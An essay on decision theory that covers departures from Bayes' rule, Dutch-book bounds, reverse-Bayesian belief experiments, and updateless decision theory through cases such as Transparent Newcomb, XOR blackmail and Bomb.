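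In games, the rule supplies beliefs about moves that should never occur. Kreps and Wilson suggested that a player whose expectations fail should turn to her second most likely hypothesis, then to her third. A Hypothesis Testing player also considers how well each hypothesis fits the move she has seen. Suppose Bob has three hypotheses about Ann, who can stay at home or go out to the theatre or a match:

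| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance that she goes out | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| She always stays at home | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| She means to stay but may slip and go to the match | 9.8% | 1% | 0.00098 |
| She goes out to meet Bob at the theatre | 0.2% | 100% | 0.002 |

If Bob follows the Hypothesis Testing rule and Ann goes out, he becomes certain that she is going to the theatre and goes there too. If he averaged instead, he would be only 67% confident, and since he needs 75% to choose the theatre, he would go to the match. If Ann knows that Bob follows the Hypothesis Testing rule, she will therefore go out, so staying at home is no longer an equilibrium.

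A theorist can test other equilibria in the same way, by asking whether any player would gain from an unexpected move if the others responded using beliefs chosen by this rule. Dominiak and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Dominiak and Lee that develops such a test for signalling games, in which a player with private information moves first and another responds. The outcome still depends on the weights. If Bob had given the theatre hypothesis half the weight shown in the table, it would have barely won, and with slightly less he would have gone to the match.

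### The cost of abandoning Bayes' rule

The main objection to replacing a model is that somebody who knows how the agent does it can take money from her without risk. A bookmaker could exploit the investor like this:

1. Before year one, he pays her $2 for a ticket that will pay him $100 if the market crashes in both years. If there is no crash in year one, she refunds him. Under the calm model, a second crash has a 1% chance after a first, so she thinks the ticket will be worth only $1 and is happy to sell.
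2. If the market crashes in year one, she adopts the fragile model and values the ticket at $20. He sells it back to her for $19, so she has lost $17.
3. So far she loses only if there is a crash. Before year one, he therefore also offers her a side bet in which she pays him 17 cents if there is no crash that year and he pays her $16.83 if there is. At a 1% chance of a crash, she considers this fair.

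She now loses 17 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. Weinstein shows that, when every possible history has positive probability, an agent is vulnerable to a Dutch book if and only if she sometimes departs from Bayes' rule.

Weinstein accepts that this is a fault but proves a limit on how serious it is. The guaranteed loss can't exceed the probability, under her initial prior, that she will ever replace her model in a non-Bayesian way, multiplied by the most she can lose on bets she makes after doing so. For the investor, this is 1% of $19, or 19 cents. In Weinstein's own example, the agent has a 5% chance of changing models and will risk at most $100 afterwards, so the guaranteed loss can't exceed $5.

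Any bet the agent accepts before changing her model has an expected value of at least zero under her initial prior. Only bets she accepts after a change can have a negative expected value under that prior, and they affect the total only in the small fraction of cases where a change occurs. Her expected loss from all the bets together, under the initial prior, is therefore at most $5. A guaranteed loss can't be larger than the expected loss, so the bets can't guarantee a loss of more than $5.

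The result depends on the agent rarely changing models, and a low threshold in the Hypothesis Testing model doesn't guarantee this. With a threshold of one in a million, an agent would reject her model of a fair coin after any twenty flips. Statisticians face the same problem when they test many hypotheses at once. The agent has to limit the total probability of all the observations that would make her change models.

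That seems to require a complete list of those observations, which she doesn't have. Weinstein's solution is to plan each change slightly in advance. Suppose she believes a coin is fair and notices that the last ten flips have alternated between heads and tails. She could decide to abandon her model if the next ten flips continue the pattern, which has a probability of 1/1,024 if the coin is fair. She counts this probability toward a lifetime limit of, say, 5%, which allows her about fifty such plans. She only has to track the plans she has actually made. If she would stay within the limit whatever she observed, the total probability of changing models is at most 5%.

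She could also avoid exploitation by refusing bets that depend on what happens after a future change of model, such as the bookmaker's ticket. Weinstein shows that her decisions about all other bets will match those of some Bayesian. In the investor's case, this Bayesian gives a crash a 1% chance in year one. For year two, the Bayesian gives a crash a 20% chance if there was one in year one, and a 1% chance if year one was quiet. This prior is coherent, though she might never have thought to write it down.

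Weinstein answers the charge of inconsistency well. A few cents of guaranteed loss matter much less than the savings an investor could lose by trusting a bad model. But his bound on the guaranteed loss doesn't show that the new model is any better, since it would hold equally for an investor who switched to astrology after every crash.

### Putting every model into the prior

A Bayesian can reply that the investor should have included both models in her prior from the start. She had already thought of the fragile model and given it a weight, so she could have averaged the two, and no bookmaker could then have exploited her. This reply seems right when the list of models is short.

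Weinstein uses a coin to show how hard it is to make the list complete. An agent whose prior contains only a fair coin must still give heads a 50% chance after a hundred heads in a row. She can correct this by allowing for coins with every possible bias. But if heads and tails alternate for a hundred flips, she becomes increasingly confident that the coin is fair and each flip independent, because half the flips are heads. She can add a hypothesis about alternating coins, but her prior will still leave out other patterns.

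There are about 10^30 possible sequences of a hundred flips. Even if only one in a billion of them would make her want a new model, she would have about 10^21 sequences to consider. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every computable theory and gives more weight to simpler ones, but no computer can calculate it. Weinstein compares an agent who must prepare for everything to a chess player who must choose a reply to every possible position before the game begins.

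The Hypothesis Testing model has much the same limitation. Ortoleva assumes that for every event, at least one candidate prior gives it positive probability. The agent therefore always has a prior to adopt, but if she never thought of the right model, she will adopt the best of the wrong ones. Weinstein's framework lets her invent a model after the surprise, which is more realistic in the tentacle case. He acknowledges that an agent who could anticipate everything would instead form a prior that included it all.

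*Open-minded updatelessness*, a forum post, discusses what an agent that commits to plans in advance should do when it becomes aware of something its prior left out. Keeping to the old plan is dynamically consistent, but the post calls this clearly undesirable if the omission was important. It recommends that the agent specify a new prior and follow the plan it should originally have made according to that prior. Conditioning can't produce the new prior because it can only redistribute probability among possibilities the old prior included.

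### When a new possibility comes to light

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism for forming the new prior. When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, she makes room for it by scaling down the probabilities of the old ones by a common factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. This is the reverse of conditioning, which scales up the probabilities of the remaining possibilities by a common factor.

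Suppose the woman is 90% confident that her tentacle is a hallucination and 10% confident that it came from surgery. A friend then suggests that somebody may have glued a realistic rubber sleeve to her arm. If she finds this as likely as not, she should give the hallucination 45%, surgery 5% and the sleeve 50%. The rule keeps the ratio of hallucination to surgery at nine to one but doesn't determine the sleeve's probability.

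Keeping the ratio makes sense only if the discovery gives her no evidence about the old possibilities. Suppose she hears about the sleeve because the police have found a nearby workshop that makes artificial tentacles and also contains surgical equipment. The equipment makes surgery more likely relative to a hallucination, so the old ratio should change. Major surprises often cast doubt on more than one belief, so reverse Bayesianism probably works best for discoveries that leave her other beliefs intact.

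### How people revise their beliefs

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested whether people keep these ratios constant. In their first experiment, 344 students in Germany watched 20 draws from an urn with 24 balls worth 80 and 36 worth 190, without knowing the proportions. They estimated the probability of each prize, with a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. The experimenters then revealed a hidden second urn and emptied its 15 balls into the first. The new balls were worth 15 for some students and 375 for others. The students then gave new estimates.

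It is hard to surprise people in an experiment without deceiving them. The researchers told some students that the first urn contained exactly two prizes, which was true at the time, and didn't let the new balls affect payment for their earlier decisions. They warned the other students that new kinds of ball might arrive, and did let the new balls affect that payment.

In all four groups, the average ratio between the two old probabilities changed by less than 0.04, compared with a true ratio of 0.67. The students were not just repeating their earlier answers, because their estimates fell by about 8 to 14 percentage points. The changes in the ratio leaned clearly in one direction in only one group, the 100 students whom the researchers had warned and who saw the high prize. In that group, 61 students moved the ratio one way and 29 the other, which is unlikely to be chance, although the average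 change was tiny.

The students could also leave some probability unassigned, to allow for a prize they had not seen. Before the second urn appeared, 327 of the 344 assigned all of it to the two known prizes, including 182 of the 193 who had received the warning. Even after the surprise, only 44 left any probability for another unseen prize. Most people don't seem to set aside probability for being wrong in a way they can't describe unless someone asks them to.

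In a second experiment, 174 students at Warwick Business School took 30 draws from each of four virtual urns. After each draw, they estimated the probability of each colour they had seen and the probability of drawing a new one. Their estimate for a new colour tended to fall as they drew more marbles. When a new colour appeared, the ratios between the probabilities they gave the old colours did not change significantly in any of the eleven statistical tests, after correction for the number of tests.

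These results support reverse Bayesianism, but somebody who never reconsiders old beliefs would also keep the ratios constant. When a third colour appeared in one urn, 78 of 173 students kept the ratio between the first two exactly the same, but 44 of those 78 had not changed either estimate. Becker (2023), in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, registered a follow-up to separate the two explanations. In this study, the contents of an urn could change completely. The 241 participants took 40 draws from each of three urns and knew when a change became possible, which was after 30, 20 or 10 draws. About half also knew that any new urn would contain five equally common colours.

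Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2024) report in *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* that when such a change is possible, people eventually replace their old model with a completely different one. When the new world still contains parts of the old one, people do not systematically depart from reverse Bayesianism. So they seem to distinguish discoveries that add to their model from those that overturn it. They may be slow to recognize the second kind, since they replace the model only "eventually".

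Whether people average competing models or select one is a separate question. Aina and Schneider (2026) tested it in *Weighting Competing Models* with 300 participants in the United States. Each participant considered two bags, A and B, containing six balls each, and two "robots", each with a different way to fill the bags. The computer chose a robot at random to fill them, then drew a ball from a randomly chosen bag. The participant saw only the ball's colour and had to estimate the probability that it came from bag A. To prevent arithmetic errors, the researchers showed, for each robot, the correct estimate if that robot had filled the bags.

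In one task, the first robot puts six purple balls in bag A and one in bag B, while the second puts one in A and two in B. The chance that a purple ball came from bag A is 6/7 (86%) if the first robot filled the bags and 1/3 (33%) if the second did. Across both robots' arrangements, seven of the ten purple balls are in bag A, so the correct answer is 70%. A participant who considered only the robot more likely to have produced a purple ball would answer 86%, and one who gave both robots equal weight would answer 60%.

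Each participant completed seven tasks of this kind. Counting answers within two percentage points, Aina and Schneider found that:

- 33% matched the better-fitting robot's prediction;
- 18% gave both robots equal weight, as if the colour had revealed nothing about which robot filled the bags;
- 12% matched the worse-fitting robot's prediction, probably often by mistake;
- 8% matched the correct Bayesian average.

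The average answer was within about five points of the correct one, but few individuals were close to it. In follow-up studies, the most common approach was still to select the better-fitting robot, even when a third robot's prediction was the correct average.

This looks like the final step of the Hypothesis Testing model, but the participants had seen nothing surprising, since a purple or orange ball was an ordinary result. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people use a threshold or that they average until something unexpected happens. The participants often selected a single model from the start.

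In this setting, selection is a mistake. If the ball in the same task is orange, the second robot fits better, and its prediction for bag A is 56%. Someone who always trusts the better-fitting robot therefore becomes more confident in bag A whichever colour she sees. She would sell a ticket that pays $100 if the bag is A for $50 before the draw and buy it back for $55 afterwards, losing $5 every time. Weinstein's bound gives her no real protection, because she departs from Bayes' rule after every draw. In half of the cases where participants saw both colours for the same pair of robots, their confidence moved in the same direction both times.

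The participants had a complete list of models and could find the correct answer by counting balls. Someone with a tentacle has neither advantage, so the participants' errors don't show that she should stick to Bayes' rule. If she can list the plausible explanations, she should average over them. If none seems good enough, she needs a new one, and she may have to act before she finds it, for example by calling an ambulance.

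## Choosing a policy for observations that may never occur

In the entry game, the incumbent had to sign a contract before it could gain from a plan it never carried out. Defenders of updateless decision theory don't think an agent needs such a contract. They judge each response by what the agent's whole policy achieves. If somebody can predict the policy, the agent can gain more from a response it never makes than from anything it does.

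### Two ways to use an observation

Updating on an observation before choosing usually leads to the same action as following the policy that looked best before the observation. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a case where the two actions differ.

A researcher has the source code of a program that trades shares and can predict it perfectly. He has written a virus that will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million within a day. He is cautious and will release the virus only if he is confident that the program will pay. A program that updates on what it observes before deciding will see that the virus has been released, compare $100 million with $150 million, and pay. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the program instead chooses its policy before observing anything, it will choose to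 refuse, and the researcher will never release the virus.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing a policy in advance can't do worse than choosing an action after each observation, because one available policy is to do whatever looks best after each observation. This is correct if we measure success by expected utility under the prior. Someone who judges responses ex post has not accepted that measure, so the argument won't persuade her.

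A policy can also matter when nobody has unusual powers of prediction. In a game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice draws a card that is either high or low and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card loses her nothing, but if she always does so, Bob will know that a hidden card is high. She will then lose a dollar half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she hides every card, including low ones, Bob will say 50% every time and she will lose only 25 cents.

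### Transparent Newcomb

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The small box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the small box behind after seeing both boxes full. In another version, the predictor fills the large box if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the small box behind after seeing the large one *empty*.

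The agent can see the large box full or empty, and in each case she can leave the small box or take it too, so there are four policies. If the predictor is never wrong, they have these results:

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Result when the predictor checks the full case | Result when she checks the empty case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | Sees it full, gets $1,000,000 | Sees it full, gets $1,000,000 |
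| Leave the small box | Take the small box | Sees it full, gets $1,000,000 | Sees it empty, gets $1,000 |
| Take both | Leave the small box | Sees it empty, gets $0 | Sees it full, gets $1,001,000 |
| Take both | Take the small box | Sees it empty, gets $1,000 | Sees it empty, gets $1,000 |

If the predictor checks what an agent would do on seeing the large box full, an agent who would leave the small box in that case gets $1,000,000. Her response to an empty large box has no effect, because she never sees one and the predictor doesn't check that response. If the predictor instead checks what she would do on seeing the large box empty, that response determines whether she gets the million. The best policy is then to take both boxes if the large one is full, and to leave the small box and get nothing if the large one is empty. An agent with this policy always finds the large box full and gets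 $1,001,000.

Expected utility doesn't restrict an idle response, just as it doesn't restrict a response to a null event, so policies that differ only in an idle response are tied. A small chance of error breaks the tie. If a predictor of what the agent would do on seeing the large box full is wrong 1% of the time, an agent who would leave the small box in either case averages $990,000. She averages $990,010 if she would take the small box only when the large one is empty.

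If the predictor checks the empty case with the same error rate, the best policy earns $990,990 on average. But one time in a hundred, an agent who follows it sees an empty box and leaves $1,000 behind for no gain. A more accurate predictor would make this rarer, but it can happen unless the predictor is infallible. In Bomb, an agent who follows the best policy would die when the predictor errs.

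An agent who follows CDT or EDT takes the small box in both versions, whatever she sees, and ends up with $1,000. Once she knows what the large box holds, leaving the small one would neither cause the large box to be full nor give her evidence that it is.

*Coherent Care* (Demski 2026) mentions further versions and suggests that the differences don't matter much on most theories. They don't matter to an agent who follows CDT or EDT, but an updateless agent has to reverse her responses between the two versions in the table. If the predictor requires her to leave the small box whether the large one is full or empty, she earns the million only if her policy is always to leave it. Demski describes a predictor who checks what the agent would do if the large box were full, but at one point he recommends leaving the small box when the large one is empty, which gains the agent nothing in that version.

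*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) adds that an agent gains nothing by choosing among policies if she still conditions on what she sees. It uses "updatelessness" only for choosing a policy without conditioning on observations. Suppose an agent sees that a box is full, conditions on that and then compares policies. She considers only cases in which the box already holds $1 million, so taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead.

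Yudkowsky and Soares give several arguments for leaving the small box when the large one is full. One is that agents who follow CDT or EDT would commit themselves to doing so if they knew about the problem in advance. Another is based on the value of information. Economists generally hold that a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off. But with a perfect predictor, an agent who follows EDT gets $1,000,000 if the large box is opaque and $1,000 if it is transparent, so she would pay up to $999,000 beforehand to have it covered. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that an agent who follows FDT does better with more information. In the example with a 1% error rate, seeing the boxes is worth $10 to her.

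Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the problem to Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which a driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him once she arrives. Standing in town with her money is like seeing the large box full. Some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the moral overtones of the rescue influence them. If so, the comparison is a weaker argument for updatelessness, because someone can think that she owes the driver for saving her life but owes the predictor nothing.

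### A letter about termites

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares use a case called XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He also predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a certain letter, and he sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

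- She has no termites, and she would pay.
- She has termites, and she would not pay.

The letter explains all this. If she follows EDT, she pays, because once she has the letter, paying is evidence that the house is sound, and losing $1,000 looks much better than losing $1,000,000.

In the 2017 dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares lists four situations: a letter and termites, a letter but no termites, termites but no letter, and neither. The homeowner's policy determines which two can occur. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%, the predictor is never wrong, and a thousand homeowners follow each policy.

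| | Homeowners who would pay | Homeowners who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with termites | No letter, lose $1,000,000 each | Letter, lose $1,000,000 each |
| 990 without termites | Letter, lose $1,000 each | No letter, lose nothing |
| Total loss | $10,990,000 | $10,000,000 |

Among people who receive the letter, everyone who pays has a sound house and everyone who refuses has termites. But when people who get no letter are included, termites are equally common among those who would pay and those who would refuse. Willingness to pay only changes who gets the letter. Levinstein and Soares slightly overstate the cost of paying when the predictor is perfect, because their formula charges the payer $1,000 even when she has termites, although she would then receive no letter and pay nothing. Refusing is still better after this error is corrected.

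A CDT agent also refuses, because paying doesn't remove termites. So does an agent who uses EDT to choose a policy before any letter arrives, because at that stage her policy is no evidence about termites. The case therefore counts against updating and then applying EDT, but it doesn't show that an agent must be updateless.

Soares's anonymous correspondent objects that never paying is the best strategy at the outset, but that paying is best for someone who is going to receive a letter. The correspondent also suspects that problems with perfect predictors are contradictory. Soares replies that the problem works just as well with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. If the prior chance of termites is 1%, a homeowner who receives the letter has a 50% chance of termites if she refuses to pay and about 0.01% if she pays. Under EDT, she should still pay. Soares also denies that paying is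 ever the best strategy, since paying never affects whether the house has termites.

Soares advises someone holding the letter to act as if she were not yet sure that her situation is consistent, rather than take the letter's arrival as given and reason about what must therefore be true. Perhaps she has the letter and no termites, in which case refusing would make her situation contradictory. Soares writes that forcing the contradiction "never works, but it always would've worked, which is sufficient". Before the predictor decides whether to send anything, he has to consider the case where she has the letter and no termites. He finds that she would refuse in it, so he can't honestly send the letter to a sound house, and nobody ever lives through the contradiction.

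He thinks all decisions work like this. A deterministic program will produce only one action, so each of the others is impossible given a full description of the program and its surroundings, but the program still has to work out what would follow from each action. Its programmers write it so that choosing a worse action would contradict its own code. On this view, the purpose of a decision procedure is to make bad outcomes inconsistent.

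Soares is right that an agent may have to reason about situations that can't occur. But the homeowner doesn't need to doubt her situation in order to refuse, because paying would waste $1,000 in any case. The advice matters more in Transparent Newcomb. An agent who sees a full box and treats its contents as settled will take both boxes. If she allows that the predictor may still be working out what she would do, she has a reason to leave the small one. Soares says he would leave it, because he wants to be the kind of agent who sees two full boxes.

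The correspondent accepts that FDT is best ex ante, but says that somebody who cares only about her own life from now on should do whatever is best given what she knows. Soares answers that anyone who can bind herself should commit now to following FDT in every problem that begins later. He concedes that no argument would persuade a consistent follower of CDT to do the same for problems that began in the past.

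Soares and Fallenstein show how this could be expensive. Suppose the researcher with the virus copied the trading program's original code, and the program can now rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay. Under CDT, rewriting is pointless because the researcher bases his prediction on the old copy, which the program can't affect. The program expects him to release the virus either way, and it would rather lose $100 million by paying than $150 million by refusing. It might even pay $49 million to avoid the change. Choosing a whole policy by its causal effects doesn't solve this. The program must also treat its choice as determining what the copy would choose, as it would under FDT.

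### Whether an unseen observation has a response

In an online discussion of Bomb, Vladimir Nesov and Said Achmiz disagreed about what it means to respond to something that never happens. Nesov imagines a program f that reads a text and outputs 0 or 1. Suppose nobody ever runs f on "green sky". Its code may still determine that f("green sky") is 0. People can also learn about this value without running f. For example, they might prove that it equals the output of another program g on "blue sky", without calculating either output.

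Achmiz answers that a function nobody calls returns nothing, so a response that never happens is nothing, rather than 0 or 1. He accepts that we can ask what someone would do if the sky turned green, but he thinks any answer has to assume that the sky really is green.

Nesov's argument is stronger on this point. An engineer can read a lift's control program and see that the lift would go to the ground floor if the smoke alarm rang. An insurer can lower the premium because the lift is programmed this way, even if the alarm never rings. A predictor likewise needs only the answer to the question that Achmiz accepts as reasonable.

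They also disagree about what an agent should conclude from seeing something. Nesov calls an observation impossible if, given the agent's policy, it doesn't actually happen. He includes very improbable events, such as making a billion dollars on the stock market by following a random number generator. On his view, an agent who sees a full box can't be sure the box is really full, because someone may only be working out how she would react. Achmiz replies that whatever is happening to him is real, and that whatever is real is possible. If the sky turned green, he would behave as if it had.

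Another participant illustrated Nesov's point with tit for tat, a program for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Suppose someone gives it a record of 100 rounds in which it always defected and its opponent always cooperated. It will cooperate next, because its opponent has just done so. But tit for tat could not have produced that record, so someone must have run it on a false history. Achmiz said the program had observed only a situation in which that history seemed to have happened, not the history itself. He agreed, though, that an agent that never doubted its apparent memories would be easy to fool.

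The example shows that an agent who knows her own policy can sometimes tell that an observation is false. Whether this applies to a full box depends on how the predictor works. Suppose an agent always takes both boxes. The predictor checks what she would do on seeing a full box, and is wrong 1% of the time. If it does this by running a detailed simulation of her before each game, she sees a full box once per game in simulation and once per hundred games in reality. About 99% of these sightings are simulated, so she has good reason to doubt what she sees.

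But a predictor might rely on the agent's past behaviour or on a proof about her code instead of simulating her. Achmiz would then be right that any full box she sees is real, and Nesov would still be right that her response to it affected the prediction.

Nesov also uses "impossible" without distinguishing negligible probability from zero, but he does not want people to ignore rare events when they happen. He says an agent's behavior in ordinary situations shouldn't change much just because those situations have a small measure, or share of reality. Measure matters when a predictor in one possible course of events examines another, so that the agent's choice affects both.

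Part of the disagreement is about what the agent values, and more information about predictors would not settle that part. Nesov imagines an agent who cares about the world where the sky is blue and would therefore choose her response to a green sky for its effects in that world. Achmiz says he cares about what happens in whichever world he is in.

### When an agent can face a problem at all

Demski raises the prior question of when we can put a given agent into a given problem. He treats a problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a course of events. To find out what happens, we run the procedure wherever the problem requires a choice, including in situations that a predictor only imagines. Each time, he gives the procedure the agent's current beliefs and preferences, along with the available actions. We can then check whether those beliefs match what happens. He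 thinks it is unfair to misdescribe a problem to an agent and then blame the agent for choosing badly.

Demski's example of a misdescribed problem is the Smoking Lesion, in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a genetic lesion tends to cause both. The agent enjoys smoking, so under CDT she should smoke. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and the agent believes that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have it. If everyone followed CDT, they would all smoke, so only 50% of smokers would have the lesion. An agent who knows that she follows CDT must therefore reject the 80% figure or think it doesn't apply to people like her. Demski concludes that we can't consistently put her into the problem.

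He proposes two ways to make this test precise. **Observation calibration** requires the agent's probabilities after each observation to equal the true probabilities given that observation, unless the observation has probability zero. A predictor can therefore consider what any agent would do if she saw a full box. If she would take both boxes and the predictor never errs, the full box never appears, and there are no true frequencies for her beliefs to match. So Transparent Newcomb passes the test for every decision procedure, while the Smoking Lesion fails it for CDT.

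**Subjective-state calibration** counts every time anyone runs the procedure with a given set of beliefs. If a predictor simulates an agent who is certain that the large box is full when it is empty, her certainty is misplaced and the problem fails the calibration requirement. Demski fixes the problem by having the agent believe only that the box *appears* full and giving her the correct probability that she is inside a prediction.

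This repair can lead her to leave the small box under CDT, and so get the million, without being updateless. If she is being simulated, leaving the small box causes the predictor to fill the real large box, which is worth about $1,000,000 to her real counterpart. If she is not, leaving it costs her $1,000. So if she cares about her counterpart's money, she should leave it whenever she thinks the chance that she is being simulated is above about one in a thousand.

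Demski prefers observation calibration because it appears to allow a wider range of problems, though he can imagine changing his mind. He concludes that UDT is optimal if we accept observation calibration and also judge procedures by their average results. EDT needs some adjustment because calibrated beliefs give probability zero to any action the agent won't take, and EDT can't evaluate an action with probability zero. One remedy Demski considers is Selten's trembling hand.

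Demski usually counts it in a procedure's favour if a problem can't arise for an agent who follows it, because nobody can then complain that the procedure would choose badly there. For example, if the predictor never errs, a homeowner who would refuse to pay can't receive the letter while her house is sound. Demski calls this a "strong heuristic thumbs-up" but allows for exceptions, and Transparent Newcomb may be one. If a perfect predictor decides whether to fill the box by predicting what the agent would do on seeing it full, someone who always takes both boxes will never see a full one. Her procedure rules out a good situation and leaves her $999,000 poorer. To judge a procedure, we therefore have to look at how well the agent does in the situations that remain possible for her.

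The philosopher David Lewis, who defended CDT, accepted that a Newcomb problem can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes knowing one's own mind. But he thought decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational. Demski replies that a designer has no reason to build flaws into an agent. He does accept that agents can be deeply mistaken about their circumstances and that Bayesian updating doesn't always make their beliefs calibrated. He would give up calibration only in exchange for results about what an agent can learn.

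Learning helps little with very rare observations, because the agent sees too few of them. Like Popper's axioms, observation calibration doesn't rule out absurd beliefs about what follows from an observation of probability zero.

### Where the prior comes from

Demski admits that UDT has a drawback that CDT and EDT avoid. It defines the best procedure for each problem that passes his test of observation calibration, but no single procedure that is best for all of them. An EDT agent needs only her present beliefs and preferences to choose, and a CDT agent also needs to know what causes what. An updateless agent also needs a prior to weigh the cases that didn't happen. The problem doesn't provide this prior, so the procedure's designer has to supply it.

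Suppose an agent might one day come across an empty large box next to a small box holding $1,000. A predictor may have left the large box empty after checking what she would do on seeing it empty, or it may just be an ordinary empty box. A policy of leaving the small box gains her about $1,000,000 if there is such a predictor and costs her $1,000 if there isn't. She should adopt this policy if, under her prior, that kind of predictor is at least about a thousandth as likely as an ordinary empty box.

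An agent who updates doesn't need to make this comparison, because once she sees the empty box she takes the $1,000 either way. The updateless agent's choice depends on the ratio between two probabilities that she may have had no reason to set carefully, as in the woman's choice between explanations of her tentacle. Evidence can still affect what the updateless agent does, since her policy can include different responses to different evidence, but she still evaluates policies using her original prior.

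It is also unclear how much the prior should include. Demski asks, among other questions, which mathematical truths it should include. Suppose that in Counterfactual Mugging, Omega uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for the $100 if the digit is odd. An updateless agent should plan to pay if its prior treats odd and even as equally likely, but should plan to refuse if its prior already includes the fact that the digit is odd.

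Demski also speculates about a theory in which an agent could reasonably refuse to pay Omega even after an ordinary coin toss. If the agent wants good results only in the real world, her uncertainty about how the coin landed is part of her uncertainty about what she values. This resembles Achmiz's remark that he cares about whichever world he is in. Demski says he has not fully worked out the idea.

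*Embedded Agency* raises the more basic difficulty that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every possible situation, which a realistic agent may be unable to do. If the woman never thought of a tentacle, she has no prior from which to derive a policy for it. She could construct one afterwards, but unless someone predicted her response, this would gain her no more than thinking sensibly that morning.

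## The Bomb case

In Transparent Newcomb, an updateless agent who follows the best policy may in rare cases leave $1,000 behind for no gain. In Bomb, which MacAskill published in 2019, the same reasoning leads to the agent's death.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes an agent who must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. She can see a live bomb in Left and will burn slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, forecast the agent's choice by running a simulation of her. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and nothing there if it took Left. The predictor had a failure rate of one in a trillion trillion (10^−24) and left a note saying that the agent would take Right. The agent has a happy life and is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

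These last details remove the usual reasons for accepting a loss on principle. Refusing to pay a blackmailer may deter the next one, but this agent has no one to deter. If she should take Left, it must be because her choice is connected to a forecast the predictor made long ago.

MacAskill says that under FDT, she should take Left. If her decision procedure's output were Left, the simulation would have taken Left too, so the box would be empty and she would save $100. Under CDT and EDT, she should take Right. He thinks FDT's answer breaks a principle that any decision theory should respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act would bring her should choose the act that brings the most.

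Some Bayesians would object that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill replies that an agent gives probability one to whatever she counts as evidence, and that a similar principle would apply if she were only nearly certain. The second reply is enough for his argument, because an agent who is 99.9% sure that the bomb is real still has an excellent reason to pay $100.

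Guaranteed Payoffs forbids taking Left, but it also forbids paying Omega once the coin has landed heads, and leaving the small box behind in Transparent Newcomb. Anyone who accepts those two choices has already given up the principle, and Bomb shows how bad the outcome of doing so can be.

### What the predictor checked

MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw, and the theories disagree in only one version of the case. A reader of his essay pointed out that if the simulation saw an empty Left box, an agent who sees a bomb should take Right under UDT too. The table gives the average cost of each policy, where V is the dollar value the agent puts on her life.

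| If Left holds a bomb | If Left is empty | Cost when the predictor checks the bomb case | Cost when she checks the empty case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Take Left | V × 10^−24 | V × 10^−24 |
| Take Right | Take Left | About $100 | $10^−22 |
| Take Right | Take Right | $100 | $100 |
| Take Left | Take Right | About $100, plus V × 10^−24 | About V |

If the predictor checked what the agent would do on seeing that Left is empty, the best policy is to take Left unless it holds a bomb. Bomb is therefore a problem for FDT only if she checked what the agent would do on seeing the bomb, and people who defend taking Left usually assume that she did.

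In that version, always taking Right costs $100 and always taking Left has an expected cost of V × 10^−24. Left is better ex ante if V is below $10^26, which is roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. For someone who values her life at $10 million, always taking Left has an expected cost of $10^−17. One commenter imagined two groups of a billion people who face the predictor every day. Each person in the group that takes Right loses $36,500 a year, while the group that takes Left loses one member about every 2.7 trillion years.

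Ex post, the bomb is there, so Right costs $100 and Left costs the agent her life.

Said Achmiz, whose argument with Nesov about unseen observations also began with Bomb, proposes following FDT except when there is a bomb in Left. This is the second policy in the table, and it costs about $100 because the predictor foresees the exception and puts a bomb in Left. Achmiz could reply that $100 is a small price, but his policy doesn't avoid both losses.

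He also asked why he should put a finite value on his life. If he valued it infinitely, FDT would recommend Right. But he would then have to pay any sum to avoid any risk of death, and people who cross a road to save money don't do that.

### The rarity of the situation

Heighn's main reply to MacAskill, in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), is that an agent disposed to take Left will almost never see the bomb. Heighn quotes another forum member, Vaniver, who compares MacAskill's objection to calling people foolish for boarding a plane that later crashed. Demski, in a comment on MacAskill's essay, compares the objection to a gambler's complaint about losing a bet when the odds were a trillion trillion to one in his favour.

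The blogger Bentham's Bulldog renewed MacAskill's objection in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), and a reader replied with an analogy to a lottery. A ticket costs $100 and has one chance in a trillion trillion of winning $1 million. Stipulating that, unknown to the buyer, this ticket will win is not a good argument for buying it. The reader thinks critics of FDT do something similar when they stipulate that the predictor has made her one error.

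Others pointed out that the passengers and the ticket buyer don't know how things will turn out, whereas the agent can see the bomb. Someone who knew that a ticket would win should buy it. Achmiz accepts that Left would be a good gamble if the boxes were closed, but says the agent isn't gambling when they are open.

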